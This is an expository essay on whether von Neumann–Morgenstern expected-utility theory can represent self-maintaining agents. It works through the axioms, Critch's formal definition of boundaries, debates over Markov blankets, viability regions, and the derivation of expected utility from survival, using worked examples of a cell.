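# Can expected-utility theory represent agents that maintain their own boundaries?

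## The expected-utility theorem and the problem of self-maintenance

Expected-utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent chooses when it cannot be sure what its choices will lead to. It describes the agent by a ranking of gambles. Its central result is that if the ranking meets a few consistency conditions, we can assign each possible outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent ranks gambles by their average utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern laid the foundations of the theory in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, first published in 1944. They came to it from economics, where they wanted an exact description of an individual's effort to obtain as much utility as possible. Researchers in game theory, operations research and artificial intelligence later adopted the theory.

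Unlike the usual individual of economic theory, a living thing has to hold itself together. A cell constantly rebuilds the membrane that separates it from the water around it, and if it stops, it soon dies and can make no more choices. Some theorists hold that expected-utility theory cannot represent this work. Whether they are right depends on what the theorem assumes.

### The four axioms

A lottery over a finite set X of outcomes is a function p that assigns each outcome x a probability p(x), where the probabilities are nonnegative and sum to one. The mixture αp + (1 − α)q of two lotteries is the lottery in which the agent faces p with probability α and q otherwise. In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Li (2025) gives an example with three outcomes, in which mixing (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) with α = 0.6 yields (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

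The agent's ranking is a relation between lotteries, where p ≿ q means the agent considers p at least as good as q, p ≻ q means it considers p strictly better, and p ~ q means it considers them equally good. The von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) axioms are four conditions on this relation.

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. For all p and q, either p ≿ q or q ≿ p, or both.
- Transitivity: the comparisons line up. If p ≿ q and q ≿ r, then p ≿ r.
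- Continuity: if p ≿ q ≿ r, there is a probability α between 0 and 1 (inclusive) such that q ~ αp + (1 − α)r. Some mixture of the top and bottom lotteries is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Independence: for every third lottery r and every α above 0 and up to 1, p ≿ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≿ αq + (1 − α)r. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which is preferred.

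The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump, which Leyton-Brown and Wright describe in *Utility and Foundations*. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it holds C, it will pay a cent to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. It then has C again but has lost three cents.

Independence has been more contested. Its rationale is that if chance delivers r, it no longer matters whether the alternative was p or q, so r should drop out of the comparison. Many people violate independence in a pair of gambles that economists call the Allais paradox, and Li describes it as often the most controversial of the axioms. For an agent with something it would never put at risk, continuity is much less of a technicality than it looks beside independence.

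Defining a lottery as only a list of final probabilities also assumes that the agent does not care whether chance operates in one stage or several. Leyton-Brown and Wright, whose version of the theorem has six axioms instead of four, list this assumption as a separate axiom called decomposability, or "no fun in gambling". Under this axiom, half a chance of half a chance of some outcome counts the same as a quarter of a chance.

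### The theorem and how the proof works

The theorem has two halves. The existence half is that for any ranking that meets the axioms there is a utility function u, giving each outcome a real number, such that

p ≿ q if and only if Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x).

The sum on each side is the expected utility of that lottery. The uniqueness half of the theorem is that if the expected utilities of another function v represent the same preferences, then v is a positive affine transformation of u, meaning that v(x) = a·u(x) + b for some positive number a and some constant b.

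The proof constructs u by comparing every outcome with a best and a worst outcome, which exist because X is finite and the ranking is complete and transitive. If these two tie, the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, and u can be 0 everywhere. Otherwise, continuity implies that for any outcome x, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as getting x for certain. Independence implies that a mixture with more of the best in it is always strictly better, so only one mixture can match x. The utility of x is the probability of the best outcome in that mixture, so the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. In Li's illustration, the best outcome is a holiday in Paris and the worst is a holiday in a remote village. A traveller who finds Rome exactly as good as a 70% chance of Paris and a 30% chance of the village has a utility of 0.7 for Rome.

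The last step is to show that averaging these numbers ranks lotteries correctly. Independence implies that replacing each outcome in a lottery with its matching mixture makes the lottery no better or worse. A coin toss between Rome and the village becomes a 35% chance of Paris and a 65% chance of the village. After all the replacements, only the best and worst outcomes remain, and the total probability of the best is Σ p(x)u(x). The agent prefers a higher probability of the best outcome, so it ranks lotteries by that sum, as the theorem claims.

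The utilities need not run from 0 to 1. Multiplying the holiday utilities by 4 and adding 1 gives Paris 5, Rome 3.8 and the village 1, and leaves the ranking of every lottery unchanged. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise have different zeros and degree sizes, but if one temperature difference is twice another in Celsius, it is also twice the other in Fahrenheit. Only the order of the outcomes and the ratios between differences in utility are meaningful, so a utility of zero does not make an outcome neutral, bad or anything else.

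The converse also holds. Peterson's *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem* treats the theorem as an if-and-only-if claim and ends by deriving the four axioms from the utility function. Parsert and Kaliszyk's *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that the axioms are necessary as well as sufficient. Continuity follows because expected utility is a linear function of the probabilities and so has no jumps, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out.

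(The exact wording of continuity matters more than one might expect. Li writes a second version of it for a proof-checking program, and this version requires some mixture of p and r to be strictly better than q whenever p ≿ q ≿ r and p ≻ r. Put q = p, and a mixture of p with something worse has to beat p itself, which independence forbids. Only an agent indifferent to everything could meet both conditions. The classical wording in the list above avoids the trouble.)

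The backwards direction of the theorem makes it testable against self-maintenance. If a self-maintaining agent has to violate one of the four axioms, no utility function over those outcomes can reproduce its ranking. If its ranking satisfies all four, such a function exists, even if one doubts that it is the right way to describe a cell.

### A ranking, not a mechanism

In Leyton-Brown and Wright's definition, a utility function represents an agent's ranking if it meets two conditions. It gives one option at least as high a number as another exactly when the agent ranks the first at least as high as the second, and it gives a lottery the probability-weighted average of the numbers for its outcomes. Both conditions compare numbers with a ranking, and neither involves anything inside the agent.

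Two bacteria could make the same choice between any two lotteries through different mechanisms. One might have a chemical network that computes something like food multiplied by probability, while the other has a handful of reflexes, such as swimming away when its membrane stretches past a certain point. The same utility function represents both. Expected utility is also not the only formula that fits these choices, since ranking lotteries by its cube gives the same order. As far as the theorem goes, then, "the agent maximizes expected utility" means only that the agent chooses as a maximizer would.

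Finding no utilities inside a cell would not refute the expected-utility theorem, and writing down a utility function for the cell would not explain how it keeps its membrane intact. Critics who say that expected-utility theory "leaves out" self-maintenance may mean that the theory supplies no mechanism for it, which is true but a weak objection to a theorem about rankings. Or they may mean that no utility function could match the choices of a self-maintaining agent, which would be a discovery if it were shown.

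### What self-maintenance adds, and the dispute of 2022

A self-maintaining agent is a system that, through its own activity, maintains the conditions it needs to continue existing and acting. In the expected-utility theorem, the agent is separate from the lotteries it ranks. Chance picks an outcome, and the agent receives it. A cell's choices can damage its membrane, so the membrane's condition belongs among the outcomes. But the membrane is also part of what makes the cell a chooser, and the axioms assume that a chooser already exists.

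Andrew Critch made this a criticism of the theory in *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022), a post on an AI alignment research forum. He wrote that most attempts to formally describe living rational agents, especially utility-theoretic ones, miss the idea that "living systems require and maintain boundaries". He excepted some recent and isolated work on embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they act on. By a boundary he meant a generalized membrane, a layer of some kind of stuff that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its environment and whose existence is not just a matter of the system's own opinion. His examples include cell membranes, skin, garden fences, computer firewalls and national borders. The *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) quotes a shorter definition he gave that year, the "approximate causal separation of regions"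 in a physical or abstract space.

The most pointed reply came from the researcher Jan Kulveit, who liked the post in general but thought its opening sentence ignored a great deal of academic research. He cited the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues, who study living systems through the free-energy principle (roughly, the idea that a system persists by keeping itself in the states it expects to be in). By Kulveit's estimate, they have written dozens to hundreds of papers on why such systems need boundaries. He also cited various papers inspired by biology and the whole field of autopoiesis, the theory of systems that continually produce their own parts, including their boundaries. He granted that this way of thinking is rarer among people "stuck too much in the VNM basin", by which he meant most of economics and game theory. Kulveit has worked with one of the theories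 he cited, and in the podcast interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (AXRP, 2024) he discusses a paper of his that treats language models as unusual cases of it.

Critch accepted the references but replied that this understanding had not adequately made its way into the utility-oriented fields, and that his post stood as a statement about those fields. Its title referred to a concept missing from utility theory, not "from the mind of all of humanity".

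Each of them seems right about a different sentence. The post's opening line does cover formal descriptions of living agents in general, and Kulveit's examples refute it. But the index page of the series, the *«Boundaries» Sequence*, already describes the subject as a missing idea in "the utility-theoretic foundations of game theory", so the narrower claim was not an afterthought. Kulveit's references also don't amount to a single rival theory that economists could import. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer examined the claim, made in more than two dozen articles, that the free-energy principle and autopoiesis fit together, and found the two less compatible than those articles suggest.

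The exchange did not address the theorem itself. Critch's post does not argue that a self-maintaining agent breaks any of the four axioms. Its technical argument concerns bargaining, where the theory needs a fallback point for each party and the axioms supply none. Kulveit showed that other fields have the concept of a boundary, which does not settle whether a utility function can accommodate it. Critch disagrees more sharply with ordinary utility theory in a later post, from December 2022. In a passage that the compilation reproduces, he explains that he avoids writing that humans "prefer" to have some boundary respected, because he wants to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences, not as a feature of them. A utility theorist would want to treat an intact boundary as one more thing an agent can rank, and to explain the agent's self-maintenance by that ranking.

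### A cell with two feeding sites

A small example shows how much the utility theorist's answer covers. A cell can feed at one of two sites. The safe site gives it 5 units of food at no risk. The rich site gives it 10 units, but with a 0.5% chance that its membrane ruptures. The cell "prefers" a site only in the sense that it would feed there given the choice.

Let the utility of a meal equal its units of food, and let rupture have a utility of −L. The safe site then has an expected utility of 5, and the rich site has an expected utility of 0.995 × 10 − 0.005L, or 9.95 − 0.005L. The safe site is better only when L exceeds 990. If rupture counted as a missed meal, with a utility of 0, the cell would choose the rich site, 9.95 against 5.

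At L = 990 the cell is exactly indifferent, and one can write its utilities in several equivalent ways:

| Outcome | Food scale | After adding 990 | From 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rupture | −990 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 units of food | 5 | 995 | 0.995 |
| 10 units of food | 10 | 1,000 | 1 |

The last column is the one from the proof. Ten units is the best outcome and rupture is the worst. The rich site offers a 99.5% chance of the best and a 0.5% chance of the worst, which is exactly as good as 5 units for certain. L therefore represents the odds at which the cell would switch sites, not how much it dreads rupture.

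On this account, the theorem handles self-maintenance well, because the cell maintains its membrane if L is large enough. But this answer depends on five parts of the theorem, and self-maintaining agents raise problems for each of them.

- The outcomes. Rupture sits in the list next to 5 units of food as though it were another kind of prize, while staying intact is something the cell has to do all the way through.
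- Continuity. L has to be a finite number, so there is always some risk of rupture that the cell will run for 5 extra units of food. Even at L = 1,000,000 it goes to the rich site once the risk drops below about one in 200,000. A cell that refused at any odds above zero would have no L.
- Independence. The cell's choice between the two sites may not depend on what would have happened if chance had brought it to neither.
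- The fixed chooser. The theorem concerns one agent with one ranking, whereas cells divide, join into larger bodies, change, and sometimes rupture as a result of what they chose.
- The missing zero point. The table puts rupture at −990 or at 0 and nothing in the cell's behaviour favours either, although for a living thing the line between intact and ruptured looks like the one place on the scale that ought to be special.

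## How a boundary is defined formally

Whether a utility function can take an intact boundary into account depends on what "intact" means. Critch's first post on boundaries relied on examples such as membranes and fences, and he supplied the mathematics in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022). He defines a living system by four properties. The system is part of the world. It has a boundary that approximately separates its inside, which he calls the viscera, from everything else, meaning that causes on one side do not act directly on the other. The boundary has active features that carry influence outward and passive features that carry it inward. Together, the boundary and viscera carry out a decision-making process that perpetuates all four properties.

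### The world in four parts

Critch models the world as a Markov chain, a sequence of states W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on in which the future depends on the past only through the present. Each state is a complete description of the world down to the last detail, not a simplified picture in somebody's head. A transition mechanism T gives the probability of each next state from the present one. Together with a probability distribution over starting states, T fixes a distribution φ over histories, the complete sequences of states. (Critch knows that this leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics, and doubts that the omission makes the concept useless.)

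He then splits the state at each time into four parts:

- V, the viscera. For a cell, this is the chemistry inside the membrane.
- A, the active boundary: the features of the boundary that the viscera mainly control, such as the beating of a flagellum. One can read these as the system's actions.
- P, the passive boundary: the features that the environment mainly controls, such as which receptors on the membrane have sugar attached. One can read these as its perceptions.
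- E, the environment, which is everything else.

The four parts together must specify the whole state of the world, with nothing counted twice. They need not be separate regions of space.

An arrow from a part at one time step to a part at the next represents a direct influence. The four parts allow sixteen such arrows, and a perfect boundary lacks four of them.

| Part at the next step | May depend directly on | Must not depend directly on |
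|---|---|---|
| Viscera (V) | V, A, P | E |
| Active boundary (A) | V, A, P | E |
| Passive boundary (P) | A, P, E | V |
| Environment (E) | A, P, E | V |

The environment can still affect the viscera, but only in two steps. Sugar in the water attaches to a receptor, which changes P, and then the cell's chemistry responds to the receptor. If the sugar seeps in through a hole instead, E changes V directly, along an arrow that the definition of a boundary rules out.

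### Infiltration and exfiltration

No real membrane is perfect, so Critch uses conditional mutual information, written I(X; Y | Z), to measure how much influence leaks along the forbidden arrows. I(X; Y | Z) is the average number of bits that someone who already knows Z learns about X from learning Y. It equals H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z), where H is entropy, the uncertainty in a variable measured in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. The conditional mutual information is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Z.

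Infiltration is leakage inward, and exfiltration is leakage outward:

Infil(φ) = Agg I((Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁); Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Exfil(φ) = Agg I((Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁); Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

"Agg" stands for some way of combining all the time steps into one number. Critch leaves the choice open and mentions an average, a discounted average and a maximum.

Suppose the water around a cell has a 50% chance of being acidic at each step, and the cell's present state, action and perceptions don't help predict whether it is. The membrane leaks, and the cell's next inner state copies whether the water is acidic with an 11% error rate. If we don't know whether the water is acidic, both values of the next inner state are equally likely, so its entropy is 1 bit. Knowing whether the water is acidic reduces that entropy to −0.11 log₂ 0.11 − 0.89 log₂ 0.89 ≈ 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.5 bits. Infiltration is the difference, about 0.5 bits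 at each step. It would be 1 bit if the copying were perfect and 0 if the error rate were 50%.

Infiltration measures statistical dependence, not damage. An error rate of 89% also gives half a bit, since the inner state is then usually the opposite of the coin. Half a bit of infiltration counts the same whether the substance is sugar or acid. Water that is always acidic produces no infiltration, however fast it pours in, which is one reason some critics want a causal measure instead.

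Measured infiltration also depends on the length of a time step. Suppose a receptor copies the coin with the same 11% error rate, and the inner chemistry copies the receptor one step later. Infiltration is zero because the influence passed through P. But if we record the same cell only at every second step, the acid at one recorded step predicts the inner state at the next, with no recorded perception in between, so ordinary sensing is counted as half a bit of infiltration. Critch suggests that one could add a parameter for the resolution of time but doesn't think it crucial. It does seem crucial for comparing two cells or setting a limit on how much leakage is tolerable.

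When infiltration and exfiltration are both zero, the system has a perfect information boundary. Critch calls the realistic case an "approximate directed Markov blanket". A Markov blanket is a set of variables that makes the inside and outside independent of each other once their values are known. This relation is symmetric between inside and outside, and "directed" means that A carries influence outward while P carries it inward.

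### A rule that keeps itself true

The remaining property concerns decisions, which Critch describes with a decision rule r that takes the present V, A and P and gives probabilities for the next V and A. Because r doesn't take the environment as an input, it can be exact only if the environment never acts directly on the viscera or the active boundary, meaning that infiltration is zero. A matching "situation rule" takes A, P and E to the next P and E, and can be exact only if exfiltration is zero.

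The definition allows any rule with these inputs and outputs. Critch's example is a system that updates its beliefs on its perceptions and then picks an action that approximately maximizes expected utility, though he thinks a rule that settles for "good enough" would be more realistic. So far, nothing in his definition conflicts with expected-utility theory, because the system inside a boundary could be a maximizer.

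The description error measures how far r's predictions are from the probabilities that T produces. One of Critch's options is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra surprise of someone who predicts with r instead of the true probabilities. With this measure, the infiltration at a given step equals the error of the best possible rule. In the acid example, a rule without access to E can do no better than predict 50–50, while the true odds are 89 to 11 one way or the other, so the average extra surprise is half a bit. Critch stresses that the description error measures only how well the rule predicts what the system will do, so a low error does not mean that the system decides well.

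He calls r a good fit over a stretch of time if the combined description error over that stretch is small. This requires that infiltration stay small throughout and that the system's own states and actions not make the rule less accurate later. The second requirement makes the definition circular, because the rule has to produce choices that keep the rule true.

For the cell with two feeding sites, each visit to the rich site carries a 0.5% risk of rupture. The rule "always go to the rich site" may predict the cell's behavior perfectly for a long time, but the membrane has only about a 37% chance of surviving 200 visits. After a rupture, the contents drift off into the water and the rule predicts nothing, because the choices it described have destroyed the cell. If a cell keeps to the safe site, the rule that describes its behavior stays accurate for longer.

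The circularity causes no mathematical problem, because one can pick a candidate rule first and then check the whole process against it. Critch justifies the condition by selection, arguing that systems that make decisions to perpetuate themselves tend to last, so the world contains more of them. He doesn't need to assume that the system wants to survive.

He also allows for boundaries that open on purpose. His example is two paramecia, Alex and Bailey, that exchange DNA. If Alex opens up in a way that leaves Bailey's decision rule running, and that rule then opens Bailey's membrane, Alex has crossed Bailey's boundary without violating it. This is sensible, but it means the infiltration formula cannot measure violation by itself, because the DNA that enters may carry just as many bits when Bailey's rule opened the membrane as when Alex tore it.

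The condition may also be too permissive. The essay *Understanding agency through Markov blankets* points out that a rock has a clear boundary, usually a more durable one than any animal's, and suggests that rocks are in some sense too independent of their environments to count as agents. Critch's formulas don't exclude things for being too independent. The rule "stay as you are" predicts a rock very well, and nothing a rock does will make the rule stop applying.

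### Which features, and whose?

Critch's formalism resembles Scott Garrabrant's earlier work on "Cartesian frames". In the comments under *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Garrabrant objected to the split into active and passive parts because some features of a boundary seem to be under the control of both sides, or of neither. He would define A as the smallest part of the boundary through which all information from the viscera flows, and P as the smallest part through which all information from the environment flows. A and P together cover the boundary but may overlap.

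Critch replied that his definition already allows each part to be a little of both. Given a list of fine-grained features, one could use the Shapley value, a game-theory formula for dividing credit among contributors, to calculate how much each side controls each feature, and then assign the feature to the side with more control. Garrabrant granted that he had been answering an older draft, but still found the forced split "a little too approximate". Critch's procedure always gives an answer, but Garrabrant doubts that the answer marks a natural category. If the cell and the water control a receptor about equally, a tiny change in either could move it from perception to action.

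Garrabrant also disliked treating the parts as physical nodes, like components in a wiring diagram. He wanted viscera, boundary and environment to be features of the world, where a feature is any property that can be worked out from the world's state. Critch comes closer to this in his text than in his diagrams, since he writes that the parts need not be distinct regions of space. Garrabrant accepted that his preferred mathematics could not yet handle the direction of information flow, so he had no replacement to offer. But the distinction between nodes and features matters a great deal for agents that move.

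### Following an agent that moves

*Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets*, published by Abram Demski in 2023, presents an argument by Sam Eisenstat. Suppose a model of a pond has one variable for the contents of each small region of water at each moment. A cell starts in the middle and swims left or right depending on where it senses sugar. If the set of variables we choose as its boundary encloses both paths, it also encloses a lot of empty water. If the set encloses neither path, the cell leaves it as soon as the cell moves. Learning which way the cell went doesn't help, because a Markov blanket is defined by the model's probabilities before the value of any variable is known.

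A model could include a variable for "the cell's state at time t, wherever it is". Demski wrote that whoever builds such a model has already identified the cell and no longer needs a Markov blanket to find it.

John Wentworth, who had used Markov blankets in his own work on agents, replied that the argument covers only "structural" blankets, which are sets of nodes that cut a network in two. He said a blanket can be any random variable that makes two groups of variables independent of each other. The temperature of the cell's surface qualifies, even though one has to look in different places to read it. Wentworth then raised the objection to his own reply that knowing which function of the pond gives the surface temperature presumably requires knowing where the surface is. Demski didn't accept this objection, arguing that someone can know that surface temperature, lighting and so on together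 form a blanket without knowing where the surface currently is.

Demski therefore withdrew the argument, noting that it had needlessly assumed that a blanket must relate neatly to a causal model. One commenter pointed out that Critch's boundary is a function of the state of the world, so it can follow the cell around. Eisenstat was only somewhat satisfied. In a causal network, the arrows between nodes determine what counts as input and output. An arbitrary function of the whole pond has no such arrows, and Critch needs a causal direction to distinguish perception from action. Another suggestion, which nobody in the thread worked out, was to build a second, coarser causal model over the detailed one, so that every intervention on the pond corresponds to an intervention on the cell.

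Allowing any function also makes boundaries too easy to find. If V contains the whole world and E contains nothing, infiltration is zero and T itself is a perfect decision rule, but this division doesn't pick out an organism. Less trivial candidates also overlap, since a liver cell, the liver and the whole animal all have something like a boundary. The philosopher Andy Clark accepts this overlap in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, and argues that the Markov property does not pick out a unique or stationary boundary in biological agents.

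*Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025), by Gunnar Zarncke, ran into a similar problem when it tried to find boundaries by computer. Zarncke simulated simple controllers in a shared environment, recorded all their variables without labels, and wrote a program to recover the agents. The program groups variables that carry information about one another, tests whether each group has a blanket up to some small leakage ε, and tries again with fewer groups if the test fails. It soon merged agents that shared resources or interacted. It also merged separate solar panels that responded to the sun in the same way. Zarncke came to think that the mergers made sense, since the blanket condition does hold for the merged group. But a decision theorist needs to separate the agents to know whose boundary is at stake.

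### A boundary in the model or in the world

Critch borrowed the Markov blanket from statistics, where it is a property of a network of variables. Friston and his colleagues had already applied the term to the physical boundaries of organisms. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, argue that this confuses a model with the thing it models. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, from "Friston blankets". A Pearl blanket is part of a model, so it may change when a scientist adds a variable to the network, even though the animal stays the same. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a real boundary in the world, and the mathematics cannot establish that one exists without further metaphysical premises.

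The journal printed replies alongside the article. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) welcomed the distinction but thought it too sharp, since interpretations can lie anywhere on a continuum between treating blankets as useful tools and treating them as real. In *Markov blankets as boundary conditions*, Sánchez-Cañizares (2022) defended the view that blankets are real. He argued that their reality depends on how physics separates any system from its environment, which requires a realist view of science.

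This criticism applies less to Critch than to Friston. Critch stipulates that his variables are the full state of the world, so his model starts with the premise that Bruineberg and colleagues want made explicit, that the boundary is part of the world and not just of a model. The problem returns when someone tries to measure infiltration, because nobody knows the full state of the world. Any measurement relies on a model that omits some variables, so two modellers could get different values for the same cell.

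Even the full state may not contain an exact blanket. Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, argue that the intuition behind blankets comes from networks without loops or time, and that exact blankets are highly unusual in living systems, where system and environment influence each other. Their argument doesn't refute Critch's definition, which has time steps and requires only approximate separation, but it does suggest that the leakage will rarely be negligible.

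Kathryn Nave (2022) argues in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* that organisms continually destroy and regenerate their boundaries. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* replaces its entire membrane in roughly four to ten minutes. Friston had contrasted the cell with a candle flame, which he said has no Markov blanket because its particles are in constant flux. Nave thinks the cell is much more like the flame. Unlike a machine, which still exists when it stops running, an organism exists only while it stays active.

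If the variables stand for particular molecules, the definition fails, because the supposed boundary will have dispersed within minutes. The boundary can outlast its molecules if the variables instead stand for an organization, such as "a closed layer of lipid around this chemistry". Critch allows this choice because his variables are functions of the world's state. He also requires the system to perpetuate its own defining properties, which partly supplies what Nave finds missing.

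But his formal version of that requirement is weaker than his verbal one. It requires only that the system's choices not destroy the boundary, and a rock meets it by doing nothing. Telling the rock from the cell would require comparing what would happen if each stopped its activity, since only the cell would be gone within a week. Neither infiltration nor description error includes that counterfactual comparison.

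### The region in which an agent can exist

An older approach defines the boundary by survival instead of separation. In the mid-twentieth century, the cyberneticist Ross Ashby described an organism's physiological limits as the edge of the region in its space of possible states where it is alive. *Viability Space Decomposition* (McShaffrey and Beer, 2026) turns this idea into a general method for models written as ordinary differential equations.

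The formal definition begins with a constraint that labels each possible state of the agent as alive or not alive. The variables it limits, such as temperature or stored energy, are called the agent's essential variables. The viability region is the set of states of agent and environment in which the agent is labeled alive. Outside this region the equations of motion are undefined, because there is no longer an agent for them to describe.

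The agent dies when the state reaches the edge of the region while moving outward. If F(x) is the velocity at a point x on the edge and n(x) is a vector pointing straight out of the region, the condition is F(x) · n(x) > 0. If the state touches the edge and turns back, the agent survives. When the agent dies, the model deletes the agent's variables and continues with only the environment.

A one-variable example shows what this adds to a simple threshold. Suppose a cell is alive when its energy store, e, is between 0 and 10, and e changes at the rate (e − 2)(5 − e). At e = 3 the rate is +2, so the store rises towards 5 and stays near it. At e = 1 the rate is −4, so the store runs down to 0. McShaffrey and Beer call states like e = 1, where the agent is alive but will eventually die, transiently viable. They call states from which the agent never dies asymptotically viable. In this example,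 the line between the two kinds of state is at e = 2, well inside the region where the cell is alive.

With two or more variables the line is harder to find, because a path that would have led to recovery can hit the edge first. A cell might die in harmful water while swimming towards food that would have restored it. The key cases are the "mortality points", where a path just touches the edge and then recovers. Tracing these paths backwards in time gives a surface, the mortality manifold, which separates the states that lead to survival from those that lead to death. McShaffrey and Beer apply the method to a network of reactions inside a cell, to a moving cell with the same physiology, and to two coupled cell networks. With several agents, whether the others survive one agent's death can depend on the state it leaves them in.

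A boundary in Critch's sense, such as a membrane, is part of the world, whereas the edge of a viability region is a set of possible states, one of which might be that the membrane has a hole of a certain size. McShaffrey and Beer take the division into agent and environment and the limits on the essential variables as given, and work out which agents survive, but Critch tries to define what makes something a separate system.

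They also differ on whether existence comes in degrees. Infiltration is measured in bits and has no natural cut-off. Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, goes further and assigns every point in space a blanket strength between 0 and 1. A graded measure suits two cases that a commenter on Critch's post asked about: a baby that acquires boundaries over years, and a person who loses agency gradually before dying. McShaffrey and Beer distinguish dying, a gradual process inside the viability region, from death, the moment when the state crosses the region's edge.

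The most important difference for expected-utility theory is that leaving the viability region is a property of a single history, whereas infiltration is a property of a probability distribution over histories. The description of an outcome can therefore include "the cell dies at step 40", and that outcome can have its own utility. But any single history taken with probability 1 has zero infiltration, because nothing in it is uncertain, even if acid pours through the membrane at every step. Infiltration can't be assigned to each outcome and then averaged, which is why a preference for low infiltration can behave strangely when lotteries are mixed.

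## Counting survival as part of the outcome

The simplest way to include self-maintenance in expected-utility theory is to describe the outcomes more fully. The set X in the theorem can be any finite set of outcomes. If "5 units of food" leaves out something that matters to the cell, we can replace it with two outcomes, "5 units of food and an intact membrane" and "5 units of food and a ruptured membrane", and apply the theorem to the longer list. The axioms and the proof don't change, because the only fact about the outcomes that the proof uses is how the agent ranks lotteries over them.

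An outcome can also be a whole history, which includes when the cell dies as well as what it eats.

### Survival probability is an expected utility

If a cell's ranking of histories depends only on whether it is alive at some fixed date, we can assign a utility of 1 to each history in which it is alive then and 0 to every other history. The expected utility, Σ p(x)u(x), is then the total probability of the histories in which the cell is alive at that date, because all other terms are zero. Maximizing the probability of survival is therefore a special case of maximizing expected utility.

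It follows from the converse half of the theorem that this ranking satisfies all four axioms, but one can also check them directly. Write S(p) for the probability of survival under lottery p. Survival probabilities are numbers, so the ranking is complete and transitive. Mixing averages them:

S(αp + (1 − α)r) = αS(p) + (1 − α)S(r).

If S(p) is at least S(q), multiplying both sides by α and adding (1 − α)S(r) preserves the order, so independence holds. To illustrate continuity, suppose three lotteries have survival probabilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.5. Mixing 80% of the best with 20% of the worst gives 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, which is exactly as good as the middle one.

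A cell with this ranking still eats, since starving cells die. It may even choose the rich feeding site, with its 0.5% risk of rupture. Suppose a cell that gets 5 units has a 99% chance of lasting until the date, while one that gets 10 units and doesn't rupture has a 99.8% chance. The rich site then gives 0.995 × 0.998, or about 99.3%, and beats the safe one. What the cell will never do is accept a lower chance of survival for the sake of food as such. (An agent that puts survival first but uses food to break ties is different, and breaks continuity.)

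### Deriving expected utility from self-preservation

*Self-preservation as a foundation of rational behavior under risk* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1986) derives expected-utility theory from self-preservation. According to Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, Karni and Schmeidler assume that an individual accumulates wealth over several periods, choosing a gamble in each, and dies if its wealth falls to zero or below. The individual chooses gambles to maximize its probability of surviving to the end.

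To see how a utility function for wealth comes out of this, work backwards. Let Vₙ(w) be the best available chance of surviving n more gambles with wealth w. With no gambles left, V₀(w) is 1 if w is above zero and 0 otherwise. With n gambles left, a gamble that changes wealth by x with probability g(x) gives the individual a survival chance of

Σ g(x)Vₙ₋₁(w + x),

where V counts as 0 once wealth has reached zero. The individual picks the gamble with the highest sum. But this sum is an expected utility, with Vₙ₋₁ as the utility of wealth. We assumed no taste for wealth at all, and the ranking of wealth gambles still meets the vNM axioms because the value function, as Robson puts it, "inherits linearity in probabilities" from the goal of surviving.

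For example, suppose a cell has to make two foraging trips. Each trip adds one unit to its energy store or removes one, with equal probability, and the cell dies if the store reaches zero. With 1 unit it survives only if the first trip succeeds, so its chance of survival is 50%. With 2 units its chance is 75%, and with 3 units it is certain to survive. These chances are the utilities of 1, 2 and 3 units. If the cell can choose between starting with 1 unit for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of 2 units and a 30% chance of death, it should take the gamble, because 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525 is more than 0.5.

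Now suppose each trip succeeds 75% of the time. The utility of 1 unit rises to 0.75, and that of 2 units to about 0.94. The same gamble is worth about 0.66, less than the certain unit, so the cell should keep the unit. The cell becomes more cautious with its energy when foraging is safer, because 1 unit is now usually enough. The utility function depends on the cell's surroundings as well as the cell itself, so a biologist who measured it in one pond could not assume that it would hold in another.

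Ranking options by the chance of survival "to the end" also requires a finite time horizon. Sinn (2003), in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, points out that a population's survival chances multiply across independent periods, so if the chance in each period stays below 1 by some fixed margin, extinction becomes practically certain in the long run. A cell with a 99.9% chance of surviving each period and a cell with a 50% chance therefore both have zero probability of living forever. Ranking them by that probability would treat them as equal, but ranking them by life expectancy would favor the first, which can expect to survive 999 more periods, while the second can expect only one.

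Sinn describes Karni and Schmeidler's goal as maximizing life expectancy, while Robson describes it as survival to the end. The two goals can conflict. In a ten-period problem, a 50% chance of lasting all ten periods and a 50% chance of dying at once gives an expected life of five periods. Certain death after nine periods gives a longer expected life but no chance of reaching the end. The theorem applies to either goal, because ranking by life expectancy means giving each history a utility equal to its length.

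The derivation assumes a goal that is already linear in probabilities, so anyone who doubts that a self-maintaining agent satisfies independence can doubt the goal for the same reason. I think its main use is to rule out the criticism that expected-utility theory conflicts with trying to stay alive. A critic therefore has to mean something more by self-maintenance, and the model does leave things out. Karni and Schmeidler's individual has a level of wealth that must stay above zero, which is a viability region with a single essential variable, but it has no membrane and repairs nothing.

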